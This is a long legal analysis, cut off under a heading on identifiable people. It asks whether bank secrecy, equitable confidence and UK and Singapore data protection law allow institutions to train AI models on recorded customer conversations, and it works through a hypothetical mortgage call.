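# Using confidential customer conversations to train AI models: what bank secrecy and professional secrecy allow

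## The question, the duties and the ways a conversation can reach a model

Banks, clinics and law firms record much of what their customers tell them in phone calls, chat sessions and emails. Developers can use these records to train artificial intelligence (AI) models that answer questions, summarise calls or draft replies. But these institutions owe their customers a duty of confidentiality, which is a legal duty not to disclose what they learn in confidence and, under some rules, not to use it for another purpose. For banks, this duty is called bank secrecy. How much training the duty allows depends on the country and on who does the training.

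In an invented example, a customer calls the bank that holds her mortgage. She says the paper mill where she worked has closed, she missed last month's payment, and her husband has started dialysis, so she can only take work near the hospital. The agent makes a note and offers to postpone two payments. The bank keeps the recording, a transcript and the note. Together they form a conversation log, the stored record of a customer's call, chat, email or chatbot session.

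The account record for the same month shows only a missed payment and perhaps a salary that stopped. The log has the reasons, in her own words, and medical information that a mortgage system has no field for. Removing such information from a call is harder than leaving a column out of a dataset, because nobody knows beforehand which sentences will mention an illness. The log also contains information about her husband, who never called the bank, may have no account there and may not know that it holds a recording about his kidneys.

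Removing the names may not hide who a customer is. If the bank replaces them with codes, the data is pseudonymised, and anyone with the key or enough context can still link it to a person. A neighbour, for example, may recognise a customer from mentions of a closed paper mill, a dialysis patient and a missed mortgage payment. Data is anonymised only if nobody can reasonably identify anyone from it, which is a much higher standard, and the exact test differs between laws.

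### From a recording to a trained model

In *Call2Instruct*, Echeverria, de Oliveira and Federson (2026) built a complete process for turning call-centre recordings into training data. They took recordings with agent and customer on separate channels, filtered out noise and the automated menu, and transcribed the speech with software. They then corrected transcription errors and masked personal details. ChatGPT rewrote what each customer had said as a short, direct question, and a search by similarity of meaning matched each question to an agent's answer. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the resulting pairs. The mortgage call might become a question about postponing payments after a job loss, with the agent's offer as the answer.

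The rewriting step matters for confidentiality because it sent customers' words, after masking, to another company's model. An institution can train on its own machines and still pass its logs to an outsider while preparing the data.

The last step is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset. A language model has billions of parameters, numbers that together determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of one) after a stretch of text. During training, software runs a text through the model and computes a loss of −log *p* at each position, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the model gives "dialysis" a probability of 0.02 after "my husband has started". With natural logarithms, the loss is about 3.9. If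 the update raises the probability to 0.05, the loss falls to about 3.0, and the model becomes a little more likely to produce that sentence. Over many examples, the model mostly learns general patterns, such as how agents phrase an offer. Sometimes, though, it retains a specific example in a form it can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation.

The form of the data affects which words the model learns to produce. With question-and-answer pairs, developers often compute the loss on the answer only, so the model is trained to produce the agent's words and uses the customer's as context. With raw transcripts, it is trained to produce the customer's words too. In *DACP*, Fu, Khasanova and colleagues (2025) at the phone-software company Dialpad trained two small models on 25 million raw but anonymised call transcripts from many organisations, about 25 billion tokens, before fine-tuning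 them on specific tasks.

Fine-tuning does not cost much either. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) report in *FinRAG-12B* that tuning a 12-billion-parameter banking model cost $1,800. They used a common shortcut that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

Putting a log in a prompt does not change the model's parameters. The model receives the text with an instruction, such as a request for a summary, and produces an answer. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). This does not require training on the emails. A searchable store works in a similar way. Software keeps documents or logs in a database outside the model, finds the passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The bank can simply delete the mortgage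 call from such a store, but there is no comparably simple way to delete it from a model's parameters.

A bank can also improve an AI assistant considerably by changing its prompts. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank improved its support assistants by revising the instructions and context it gave them and testing each version. In the assistant for card deliveries, a customer-satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions, and the share of cases that customers resolved without a human rose by 29 points. Confidentiality still matters with this approach, because the assistants work with real customer data, including balances, transactions and addresses, and a vendor receives the text of any prompt that runs on its servers.

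### Four uses of a log

In-house training means that an institution trains a model on its own logs, using its own systems, without sharing the logs with outsiders. The digital lender Ryt Bank has the systems to do this. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes the bank's in-house model, which has under 10 billion parameters, and treats internal development as a regulatory requirement because financial regulators expect verifiable control over training data. A bank that can train in-house still has to decide whether to use customers' calls.

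In vendor-hosted tuning, a vendor (an outside company that supplies or hosts the AI model or the contact-centre software) trains a private model for the institution alone and on its instructions. The mortgage call leaves the bank, but only the bank benefits from it.

In a vendor's own training, the vendor uses the logs to improve models it offers to others. One example is the banking model from Katerenchuk and colleagues, who worked at the software companies Kasisto and Backbase. Of its 98,648 training examples, 17,795 derive from real banking conversations, and the model now runs at more than 40 financial institutions. The law firm Pinsent Masons has warned that a financial firm whose customer data improves a supplier's model may be helping its own competitors.

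Leak through output, the use that nobody intends, happens when a trained model reveals something from a log to a person who should not have it. Any kind of training on logs can cause this. The recipient can be a bank employee, such as one who lives on the caller's street and learns of the dialysis from an internal assistant.

The question matters in late 2026 because AI vendors want companies' data to train their own models. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from companies in finance, biotech and energy, and that many of these companies are wary. Some have refused because they fear helping a future competitor, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). Banks' data includes years of lending decisions. Recorded calls contain similar expertise, mixed with other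 people's confidential information.

### Five layers of law

The legal scholar Dora Neo, drawing on eight jurisdictions in *A Conceptual Overview of Bank Secrecy*, concludes that contract is the most important source in private law of a bank's duty of secrecy to its customer. German banks promise secrecy expressly in their standard terms. Where the contract does not mention secrecy, courts in many common-law countries imply the promise, following the English case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924). The barrister Ian McDonald (2026) explains in *A Bank's Duty of Confidentiality* that the duty covers the account and other matters the bank discovers during the relationship, which should include the mill and the dialysis. A customer who proves a breach can claim damages.

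Equity, the part of English-derived law that enforces obligations of conscience, can impose a duty without any contract. *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969) concerned moped designs that one side had shared in failed negotiations. The court required three elements: information with the quality of confidence, circumstances that imply an obligation of confidence, and unauthorised use of the information to the detriment of the person who shared it. This duty could protect someone who asks about a mortgage and then goes elsewhere. English courts have since developed a separate claim for misuse of private information, which does not require any earlier relationship. It may suit the husband best because he has told the bank nothing, although Neo regards its application to banks as unsettled.

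Secrecy statutes can make a breach a crime. Of the eight jurisdictions Neo covers, only Singapore and Switzerland do this for bank secrecy, both in provision 47 of their banking acts, with penalties that include fines and imprisonment. Statutes also set their own exceptions. Singapore's has more than twenty, including one for outsourcing, and Neo considers those that serve banks' operations wider than the common law allows.

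Lawyers and doctors must follow professional codes of conduct as well as the general law. The judges in *Tournier* compared bankers with these professions, but one of them, Lord Justice Bankes, cautioned that the duty need not be the same for each occupation. The duty does differ in Belgium, where the Supreme Court decided in 1978 that the criminal provision on professional secrets, which covers doctors and pharmacists, did not extend to bankers. If the caller had told her story to a clinic or a solicitor, stricter rules might well have applied to the same words.

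Data protection law applies to organisations that handle information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone gave it in confidence. Britain's main instruments are the UK GDPR, its version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the Data Protection Act 2018. They require an organisation to have a legal basis for what it does with personal data, to tell people about it, and to meet stricter conditions for health information. Pinsent Masons sees a likely gap where a supplier retrains a model on a financial firm's customer data, because there may be no legal basis for that purpose and the customers may not have been told.

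### Why one permission is not enough

These duties mostly apply together. McDonald describes British data protection law as operating alongside the common-law duty, so complying with one does not settle the other. Suppose the bank decides that its legitimate interest in better service is a sufficient legal basis for sending calls to a vendor for training. Data protection law includes that basis and does not require consent for it. Under its contract with the caller, however, the bank still needs her consent or another of the exceptions in *Tournier*, and McDonald thinks the exception for a bank's own interests is unlikely to cover a wish to improve its commercial position.

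The customer can waive secrecy over her own affairs, but it is far from obvious that she can waive it over her husband's illness. In Singapore, the exceptions in the Banking Act permit disclosure but do not require it, and a bank may promise its customer more secrecy than the Act demands. A transfer to a vendor could then be lawful under the Act and still breach the contract. The duties do not simply accumulate there, however, because the Court of Appeal held in 2009 that the statutory regime had displaced the implied term from *Tournier*.

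### Disclosing and using

Disclosing information means letting another person have it, but a bank can use information without anyone new learning it. In *Tournier*, Lord Justice Scrutton described the banker's implied promise as a promise not to disclose, so on a literal reading the bank does not break it by training a model in-house on the mortgage call. Under *Coco*, however, the wrong is unauthorised use, so the same training could be a breach of confidence. The caller would probably still have to show detriment, and it is hard to say what she loses when her words change some parameters in her own bank's model.

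| Use | Who newly receives the log or its contents | Whose purpose the training serves |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Nobody outside, unless data preparation runs through an outside tool | The institution's |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | The vendor | The institution's |
| Vendor's own training | The vendor | The vendor's, and that of its other clients |
| Leak through output | Whoever sees the output | Nobody's |

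When a vendor hosts the tuning, legal systems differ on whether giving it a conversation log counts as disclosure. A vendor that acts only on the bank's instructions looks in some ways like part of the bank.

In *CF Partners v Barclays* (2014), an English court held a bank liable for misusing a client's confidential information. The client had approached Barclays for finance for a project, and the court found that Barclays and a second company had misused its information to set up a partnership between themselves. The court awarded €10 million, according to Counsel's *CF Partners UK LLP v Barclays Bank plc and another*. The case only partly supports an objection to in-house training, because Barclays used the information against its client's commercial interest, whereas training a help line on mortgage calls is closer to the reason the customer rang.

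The closest older authority on leaks is a House of Lords case about accountants, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). KPMG had learned a great deal about the prince's assets while supporting him in litigation, then agreed to help Brunei's state investment agency trace money, against his interests. It put the new team in separate rooms with separate file servers, deleted the old electronic files from its own servers and had staff swear that they held no confidential information about him. The House of Lords still granted an injunction. Lord Hope reasoned that a solicitor's duty goes well beyond avoiding deliberate disclosure, and that KPMG, doing similar work, owed the same protection, including against careless or inadvertent disclosure. The ruling protects a former client against an adversary, so it does not transfer directly to a bank's ordinary customers. But Lord Hope also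 reasoned that once information has got out, it may be very difficult to prove how, when and to whom, and this applies to a trained model too.

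## England: the Tournier duty applied to a bank's conversation logs

England has no general statute on bank secrecy. Its judges, unlike Singapore's, still treat a bank's implied promise of confidentiality, recognised in Tournier in 1924, as the main rule. The case concerned what a bank manager said on the telephone.

### What the manager said

The customer in the Court of Appeal case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924) had overdrawn his account by a little under £10 and agreed to repay £1 a week, but he stopped after three payments. In June 1922 he started a three-month job as a salesman with Kenyon & Co. Shortly afterwards another customer of the same branch wrote him a cheque for £45, which he signed over to someone else instead of paying it into his account. When the cheque came back to the branch for payment, the manager, Mr Fennell, asked the bank that had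 collected it who its customer was, and learned that the customer was a bookmaker.

Fennell then telephoned Kenyon & Co. to ask for Tournier's home address. He told two directors that Tournier owed the bank money, had not answered its letters and seemed to have paid a bookmaker. The company did not renew Tournier's employment, and he sued for slander and for breach of an implied promise of secrecy. He lost at trial, where the jury decided that Fennell had spoken on a reasonable and proper occasion and had caused no actual damage.

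On appeal the judges held that the bank had made such a promise and had broken it. A bank must not disclose to third parties the state of a customer's account, the customer's transactions with the bank, or anything else it learns about the customer through keeping the account. Tournier had claimed that this duty was absolute, but the judges allowed four exceptions. A bank may disclose information when the law compels it to, when it has a duty to the public to do so, when its own interests require it, or when the customer expressly or implicitly consents.

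The judges disagreed about whether the bank owed Tournier secrecy about the bookmaker, because that information had not come from Tournier's own account. Lords Justices Bankes and Atkin thought it did, because the bank had learned the information as a banker while Tournier was its customer. Lord Justice Scrutton thought the bank owed secrecy over the cheque only to the customer who had written it.

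The duty continues after the account closes, and generally after the customer dies, according to Legal 500's *Banks' Duty of Confidentiality*, a guide to the law of Mauritius that summarises the English rules. A bank therefore cannot treat a recorded call as its own once the caller has paid off her mortgage. Lenders that are not banks may owe a similar duty. Tyree's *Tournier unbound* describes a 2014 High Court case, *AVB v TDD*, a dispute between a solicitor and a sex worker in which the judge saw no reason not to apply the *Tournier* principles to other confidential business relationships.

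### Compulsion of law and public duty

Compulsion of law is now by far the most used of the four exceptions. McDonald counts dozens of statutes that require banks to disclose customer information, and some require a bank to report on its own initiative. Each has a defined purpose. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, for example, applies only where the bank knows of or suspects money laundering, and it does not permit the bank to share customer information generally. McDonald advises banks to identify the precise legal basis and provide only the information it requires. No British statute requires a bank to train a model on its calls. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, requires firms to record certain calls about investment dealing, but that duty is not a reason to reuse the recordings.

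The public-duty exception covers threats to national security and the prevention of crime or fraud. It has lost importance because legislation now deals with most such disclosures. A bank that shared recordings of suspected fraudsters to build a scam detector might plausibly rely on the exception. The bank would have trouble justifying the use of unrelated conversations, such as a woman's account of her husband's illness.

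### The bank's own interests

Lord Justice Bankes illustrated this exception with a bank that sues over an overdraft and states the amount in its claim. Lord Justice Atkin required the disclosure to be reasonably necessary to protect the bank's interests. If the mortgage caller stopped paying altogether, the bank could tell a court about her arrears.

In *Primary Group (UK) Ltd and others v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014), the High Court considered how much further a bank may go. An insurance group had borrowed from RBS. The bank's sister company, the insurer now called Direct Line, competed with parts of the group's business. When the group broke conditions of its loan, the accountants KPMG wrote detailed reports on its finances, at the group's expense. RBS wanted an insurer's opinion, so it passed the reports to Direct Line.

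Mr Justice Arnold found that RBS had broken the assurances of confidentiality it gave the group. He also concluded that, even if only the *Tournier* terms had applied, the disclosure was not reasonably necessary. RBS could get general advice from Direct Line without showing it the customer's information, and had done so. It already had KPMG's expertise, and the department that asked for the review did not use it. RBS had also failed to obtain proper confidentiality protection from Direct Line, which exposed the group to the risk of misuse, even if only subconscious.

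Those remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges, but the reasoning applies easily to training. A bank that sends calls to a vendor to improve its help line would have to explain why invented calls, or calls from customers who had agreed, would not be enough. Nubank's gains from rewriting its assistants' instructions would weaken the bank's case, as would McDonald's doubt that a wish for commercial advantage is enough.

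The bank's argument would be strongest if the model protected it in a stricter sense, for example by detecting agents who give unlawful advice for which customers could sue. That purpose comes closer to Lord Justice Atkin's wording, but the bank would still have to show that it needed to use an outside company and that the company needed the calls as recorded.

### Implied consent and the secret references

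Banks used to answer each other's enquiries about whether a customer could be relied on to pay a debt. In 1924, Lord Justice Atkin did not decide whether this practice was lawful, but said that only the customer's implied consent could justify it. The question stayed open until *Turner v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc*, reported in 1999.

Turner's accounts were overdrawn, and in 1987 RBS obtained judgment against him for the debt. Between March and May 1989 it answered eight enquiries about him from National Westminster Bank, according to a note by the law firm Macfarlanes on Mondaq. Hammond Suddards' *The Duty of Confidentiality* (1999) gives the bank's coded reply, that Turner "appears to be fully committed at present". RBS, which had not asked Turner's permission, argued that giving references was standard practice among banks, and that anyone who opened an account agreed to standard practice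 whether or not they knew of it.

The Court of Appeal rejected this. The Australian legal scholar Alan Tyree explains in *Implied consent* (2000) that a usage binds someone who has not expressly agreed to it only if it is "notorious, certain and reasonable" and not contrary to law. Notorious here means generally known. Turner did not know of the practice, the bank had done nothing to tell him, and its internal documents showed a policy of hiding the references from customers. The court found it unacceptable for banks to agree on a practice among themselves, follow it without telling customers and then hold customers to it because every bank did the same. *Bankers' References and the Bank's Duty of Confidentiality* (2000), in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, explains the decision by who controls banking practices. Banks design them, so it makes sense to apply them between banks, but customers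 have no say in them and may never have heard of them.

A practice can still bind a customer who has not heard of it. In *Tidal Energy v Bank of Scotland* (2014), a company had sent money through CHAPS, a British same-day payment system. New Law Journal's *Banking* (2014) reports that the Court of Appeal took the company to have contracted on the basis of a settled practice that the receiving bank does not check the payee's name. According to the Australian legal journal Hearsay, the practice was not an express term, the customer was unaware of it and the court was divided. That practice governed how the banks carried out a payment the customer had ordered. Training a vendor's model on mortgage calls looks much more like the references in *Turner*, which used a customer's information for somebody else's benefit.

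A bank that relies on its privacy notice is in a better position than RBS was, because it has published the notice and can argue that the caller kept using the bank when she could have read it. But data protection law requires the bank to issue the notice, and customers do not have to agree to it. Most will not have read it, and a borrower who has missed a payment can hardly move her mortgage elsewhere because she objects to what it says about AI. The courts construe implied consent narrowly, so a notice alone is weak support for giving customers' calls to a vendor.

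Many callers hear a recorded announcement that the bank may record the call "for training purposes". Most people take this to mean staff training. A bank might argue that "training" also covers machine learning, but a customer cannot sensibly give implied consent to a meaning she has no reason to think of. Few people would call fine-tuning models on these recordings a notorious practice, either, since banks recorded calls for years without doing it.

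### Consent in standard terms

Express consent is more straightforward, and *Primary Group* shows how much it can allow. RBS's standard terms for business accounts contained something close to a training clause. Read literally, it allowed the bank to pass a customer's confidential information to any company in the group to help that company develop services and systems, including ones that competed with the customer's. The judge agreed that customers would be horrified by the clause and was surprised that RBS thought one so wide was justified, but he found nothing in its wording to support a narrower reading. He also thought RBS had drawn enough attention to the clause for it to become part of the contract with a customer who agreed to it.

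The clause did not protect RBS because the insurance group had accepted those terms when it opened one current account, and the judge confined them to information connected with that account. The KPMG reports went far beyond it. By the same reasoning, a clause that the mortgage caller accepted when she opened a savings account may not cover what she says about her mortgage.

A specific assurance can also override a printed term that contradicts it, if the customer relied on the assurance in making the contract. Suppose the agent says that only the hardship team will be told about the caller's dialysis, and the caller then agrees to a new payment plan. If the bank later cited its general clause on service development, it would have to explain why the assurance did not override that clause. The recording would prove that the agent gave the assurance.

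Private customers have further protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment, contrary to the requirement of good faith. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court adopted the European law test of whether a trader who dealt fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Terms must be in plain language, and courts read ambiguous terms in the consumer's favour. The insurance group in *Primary Group* did not have these protections because it was a business.

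A borrower might well agree, if asked, to let her own bank use a masked transcript to improve its hardship line. She would be very unlikely to agree to let a software company use her account of her dialysis in a product it sells to other lenders, with no benefit to her. A bank that covers both uses in a single sentence about improving services risks having a court strike down the clause. Tyree's doubt about consent in standard forms also applies, because the customer either does not know what she is agreeing to or has no real choice.

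### Using a call without disclosing it

A bank that trains a model in-house discloses nothing to a third person, because software on its own servers is not a person and the engineers who prepare the transcripts are its staff. This holds only if the bank itself does all the work. Many banking groups put their technology staff in a separate subsidiary, and disclosure between companies in a group can be a breach, as it was in *Primary Group*.

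A customer who objects to in-house training would therefore rely on the equitable duty of confidence, as set out in *Coco v Clark*. Under the *Coco* test, an obligation arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the information was given in confidence. In *Primary Group*, the High Court added to the three *Coco* elements a requirement that the user have no lawful excuse. The judge, Mr Justice Arnold, also used the reasonable-person standard to decide how far the obligation extends. For the mortgage call, the question is what a reasonable bank would have understood the caller to be permitting.

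The nearest decision against a bank for using information is the High Court's *CF Partners (UK) LLP v Barclays Bank PLC* (2014). The client wanted to buy Tricorona, a Swedish company that held rights to carbon credits. Many of the credits came from large hydroelectric schemes, and many in the market doubted they would sell for much. The client explained to Barclays why it disagreed, and supplied spreadsheets and evidence of demand. A Barclays manager who had worked on the client's project then used what she had learned to build the bank's own relationship with Tricorona. Her colleagues reopened the project files and took figures from them. Barclays eventually bought Tricorona itself.

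Mr Justice Hildyard held that if confidential information changes a recipient's perspective, this is misuse only when the change leads the recipient to use the information for a purpose other than the one for which it was given. Subconscious use counts. He did not believe that the manager could have kept what she knew in separate compartments, and in *Primary Group* Mr Justice Arnold had expressed the same scepticism about people's ability to do so.

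In-house training seems closer to the reopened files than to a changed perspective, because it starts when somebody decides to copy the transcript and use it for a new task. A bank could compare the model to an experienced agent, since it has become better at offering postponed payments after many calls and it may be impossible to trace anything in its parameters to one caller. What the model retains matters for harm, but the use has already taken place. It would not help the bank that no employee knew of the dialysis. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), the Court of Appeal held a company liable for designing a carpet grip from an inventor's idea, even though the company had not realised where the idea came from.

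The bank's strongest argument is that a reasonable bank could treat improving the service a caller was using as part of the purpose for which she spoke. Callers expect a competent help line. They know that managers listen to calls, use them to coach staff and rewrite scripts afterwards, and they do not regard this as a betrayal. An Australian court accepted, in a passage that Mr Justice Arnold quoted with approval, that some obligations of confidence do not limit how the recipient uses information, provided he does not disclose it. The court required an abuse of confidence before it would find a breach. The English Court of Appeal took a similarly conscience-based approach to anonymised prescription data in *Source Informatics*.

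The argument is convincing only for some kinds of training. A model that helps agents handle hardship calls, trained on transcripts without names or medical details, serves the purpose of the call. If the bank used the same recording to teach a model which borrowers are likely to default, it would be using the caller's candour against people like her, and possibly against her. The case would then be much closer to *CF Partners*.

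In *CF Partners*, the High Court recognised that where the parties have agreed how one of them may use confidential information, equity ordinarily adds nothing. A bank could therefore argue that *Tournier* already defines its duty, and that the duty covers only disclosure. But the implied promise does not address use, and nobody negotiated it. Mr Justice Hildyard also allowed for wider duties in unusual cases, observing that "contract does not necessarily assuage conscience". He disregarded a one-year limit on confidentiality partly because Barclays had not revealed a conflict of interest before the parties agreed the limit. A bank that obtained broad consent while hiding its plans to involve a vendor might face the same objection.

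The customer's claim is weak on detriment. Mr Justice Hildyard left open whether a claimant must prove it, since CF Partners had plainly suffered it. In the *Spycatcher* litigation of the 1980s, Lord Keith thought it was enough that the information was disclosed to people the claimant would prefer not to know it. That view would help a caller whose transcript went to a vendor's staff, but not one whose words only her own bank's software had processed.

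She would also recover little. Judges in both 2014 cases asked what the customer could reasonably have charged for releasing the bank from its duty. The €10 million award to CF Partners reflected the value of the deal. The insurance group received £5,000, which the judge worked out from the time that two Direct Line employees had spent on the reports. Direct Line had never misused the reports, but the judge made the award because the group had borne the risk of misuse. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018) the Supreme Court narrowed this kind of award, but breach of a confidentiality agreement can still qualify. The release fee for one mortgage call among a hundred thousand would be tiny, which may help to explain why customers have not brought the question to court.

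### When a vendor receives the call

A vendor is a third party in the ordinary sense, and *Tournier* contains no general exception for outsourcing. Banks routinely give customer data to technology suppliers, usually relying on their standard terms to permit it. Without such a term, the bank would have to argue that a supplier which only follows instructions is an extension of the bank. *Primary Group* weakens that argument, because RBS was liable even though the court found that Direct Line had used the reports only to advise RBS. But Direct Line competed with the customer, had given no formal undertaking and had set up no information barrier. A bank would have a much stronger case than RBS had if its vendor kept the data separate, trained a private model and then deleted the transcripts.

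The vendor can also be liable in its own right. Mr Justice Arnold considered a recipient who knows that information is confidential to another person but reasonably believes that the supplier may pass it on for a particular purpose. The recipient is not liable if it keeps to that purpose, even if the supplier had no right to share the information, but it is liable if it uses the information for a different purpose. It is also liable if it uses the information without making enquiries that a reasonable recipient would have made.

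A vendor that tunes one bank's model as instructed should not be liable in equity unless something suggests that the bank had no right to send the calls. A vendor that adds the calls to the training data for its general product is at much greater risk, because it knows that the recordings are of people talking to their bank about debts and illness. A contractual promise from the bank that it has all necessary rights would help to show that the vendor reasonably believed the bank could share the calls, but it would help much less if the bank's published terms don't mention any such rights.

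### People who never called the bank

The husband with kidney disease probably has no claim under the *Tournier* duty, because he is not the bank's customer on this mortgage. An Australian appeal court reached the same conclusion in 2011 about non-customers who had guaranteed a customer's debt. Tyree points out that the result was absurd, since two of the guarantors happened to be customers of the bank and two were not, so only the first two could claim confidentiality. English courts are not bound to follow the decision, but the contractual duty does arise from a contract with the customer.

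An equitable duty of confidence does not require a contract, and here the husband may have a better case than his wife. His illness is confidential to him. His wife told the bank about it to explain why she could only work near the hospital, and the bank could reasonably assume that she was entitled to do so. On Mr Justice Arnold's analysis, the bank then owes the husband a duty to use the information only for that purpose, and would be liable to him for using it for another without a lawful excuse. A training clause that his wife accepted does not settle the matter, because he never agreed to it. In most calls the bank will not know who he is, so it cannot ask for his agreement.

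A bank could remove what callers say about other people before training, but software that looks for names would miss a sentence such as "he started dialysis in March".

### Data protection as a separate test

A bank that satisfies the law of confidence must still comply with the UK GDPR. The regulation's purpose-limitation principle requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. If the bank notified the caller before she spoke that it would train a model on the call, training is one of the original purposes and the bank must justify it as one. For calls recorded before the bank began giving this notice, training is a new purpose, and the bank must show that it is compatible with the original ones.

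The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the compatibility test in a new Article 8A. An organisation must consider any link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards in place. When a bank trains a help line in-house, the link is close and masking counts in the bank's favour. Health information counts against it, and so does the relationship, because a borrower in difficulty has little choice about speaking to her lender. The link is much weaker when the call is used to train a vendor's general product.

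The 2025 Act also lists purposes that count as compatible automatically, including crime prevention, emergencies and the protection of vulnerable people. Training AI models is not among them. Scientific research can qualify, and the Act defines it broadly enough to include commercial research and technological development, but the exemption requires safeguards and work that can reasonably be described as scientific. It is doubtful that routine tuning of a customer-service product would qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, took the view in its 2024 consultation on generative AI that developing a model and using it in an application are separate purposes, so a bank cannot rely on one explanation for both.

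The 2025 Act explicitly provides that compatibility is not itself a legal basis. The bank might rely on its legitimate interests, but it must weigh the benefit of training against the interests of the people in the recordings. Legitimate interests are not enough for processing health information, which also requires one of the conditions in Article 9, such as explicit consent. Consent included in general mortgage terms would not meet that standard. A condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a bank to record a customer's illness to help someone at economic risk, but it does not cover product development. In practice the bank would have to remove the mention of dialysis from the transcript before training. The software that finds and removes such passages also processes health data, so the bank needs a condition for that step as well.

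The UK GDPR requires the processing of personal data to be lawful in general, and the Information Commissioner's guidance treats a breach of confidence as one way for it to be unlawful. A bank that breaks its promise of secrecy by sending customer calls to a vendor is therefore likely to break data protection law too.

### The mortgage call and the four uses

No English court has ruled on whether a bank may use customers' calls to train a model, for any of the four uses. The table below gives the most likely answers based on older cases, assuming the bank has only a general privacy notice and no specific consent.

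| Use | Promise of secrecy (*Tournier*) | Duty in equity | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Probably no breach if a single company does everything | Open; depends on how close the model's task is to the reason for the call | Possible for a help line, after removal of health details |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | Breach unless the bank's terms cover it or a court treats the vendor as part of the bank | Vendor probably safe if it follows instructions | Possible, with a contract that binds the vendor to the bank's instructions |
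| Vendor's own training | Breach | Bank and vendor both exposed | The vendor needs its own legal basis; compatibility unlikely |
| Leak through output | Breach if the recipient is outside the bank | Disputed | Possible breach of the duty to keep data secure |

Leaks are the least settled of the four, even though the harm is easiest to see. If an assistant trained on the mortgage call describes a family near the closed mill to another customer, the bank has disclosed the caller's information to a third person, and no exception applies. The caller would still have to prove that the answer came from her call and not from a good guess or a local newspaper. If the recipient is a colleague of the agent, the position under *Tournier* is less clear, because an employee is not obviously a third person, even one who has no need for the information and may live next door to the customer.

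Against an equitable claim, the bank would probably cite *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021). Hackers had taken customers' data from a retailer's systems, and the High Court struck out the claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information because those wrongs require a positive act by the defendant, not just a failure to keep others out. An outsider who extracts training data from a model resembles the hackers. But the retailer had only stored its data, whereas a bank that trains on the call has chosen to build the caller's words into a system that answers other people's questions. A court could well regard that choice as the positive act missing in *Warren*.

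## Singapore: statutory bank secrecy and the 2026 rules on AI training notices

Section 47 of Singapore's Banking Act 1970 makes it a crime for a bank to disclose customer information except for purposes on a fixed list. A Singapore bank that sends a mortgage call to a vendor therefore cannot argue, as an English bank can, that its own interests required the disclosure or that the customer implicitly agreed. But the list includes outsourcing, which has no equivalent among the English *Tournier* exceptions, so a Singapore bank may have a stronger legal basis than an English one for sharing customer information with a vendor.

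Section 47 covers only disclosure. Whether a bank may use a call to train AI models depends mainly on the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA). The regulator that enforces the PDPA published guidelines on generative AI in July 2026.

### The ban and its exceptions

Under section 47(1), a bank in Singapore and its officers must not disclose customer information "in any way" to "any other person" unless the Act expressly provides for it. The Third Schedule lists the exceptions, with the purpose of each, the people who may receive the information and, in some cases, conditions. An individual who breaks the ban faces a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. A company faces a fine of up to S$250,000.

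Singapore's earlier bank secrecy law was stricter. According to Singapore Law Watch's legal guide *Banking and Finance*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, recognised that the law was hindering banks, which had found it difficult to outsource data processing or turn mortgage loans into securities. Parliament replaced the secrecy section in 2001 and widened the exceptions.

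None of the exceptions generally allows disclosure for the bank's own interests. A bank may disclose information in a lawsuit against the customer, or tell other card issuers that it has cancelled a defaulter's card. An older text of the Act, in DataGuidance's *The Banking Act*, also let banks share customers' names, identities, addresses and contact numbers with other financial institutions for marketing. That exception, which is not in Singapore Law Watch's later list, would not have let a bank pass on what a customer told it by phone.

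The exception for risk management lets a Singapore-owned bank share customer information with its parent bank, or with a sister company that its head office has designated in writing. The bank could perhaps use this exception to have the sister company build a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It would need a different exception to have the same company improve the hardship line, although most callers would much prefer that use.

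### *Susilawati* and the end of implied consent

In *Susilawati v American Express Bank Ltd* (2009), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that section 47 is "the exclusive regime governing banking secrecy in Singapore" and leaves no room for the four exceptions in the English case *Tournier*. The trial judge had described the statutory exceptions as a close parallel to *Tournier*, and the Court of Appeal wanted to remove any doubt. The appeal did not depend on this point, since it concerned money a customer had pledged as security for her son-in-law's debts and failed on other grounds, but Singapore Law Watch treats the point as clear law.

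The trial judge also said that, under section 47, "nothing less than a written consent" from the customer would do. The Court of Appeal quoted this without disagreeing. A Singapore bank therefore cannot rely on general industry practice, as the Royal Bank of Scotland tried to do in *Turner*, even if training on calls became so common that every customer knew about it.

The ruling may also leave customers with less protection. *Tournier* covers anything a bank learns about its customer through keeping the account, whereas the Singapore statute covers only information relating to an account. If a caller mentions an illness that has nothing to do with her loan, section 47 may not apply, and after *Susilawati* it is uncertain whether an implied promise could protect that information. She could still sue for breach of confidence, because Singapore inherited English equity. The problem hardly arises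 in the mortgage call, because the caller mentions the mill and the dialysis to explain a missed payment, so both relate to her account.

### Named customers and identifiable people

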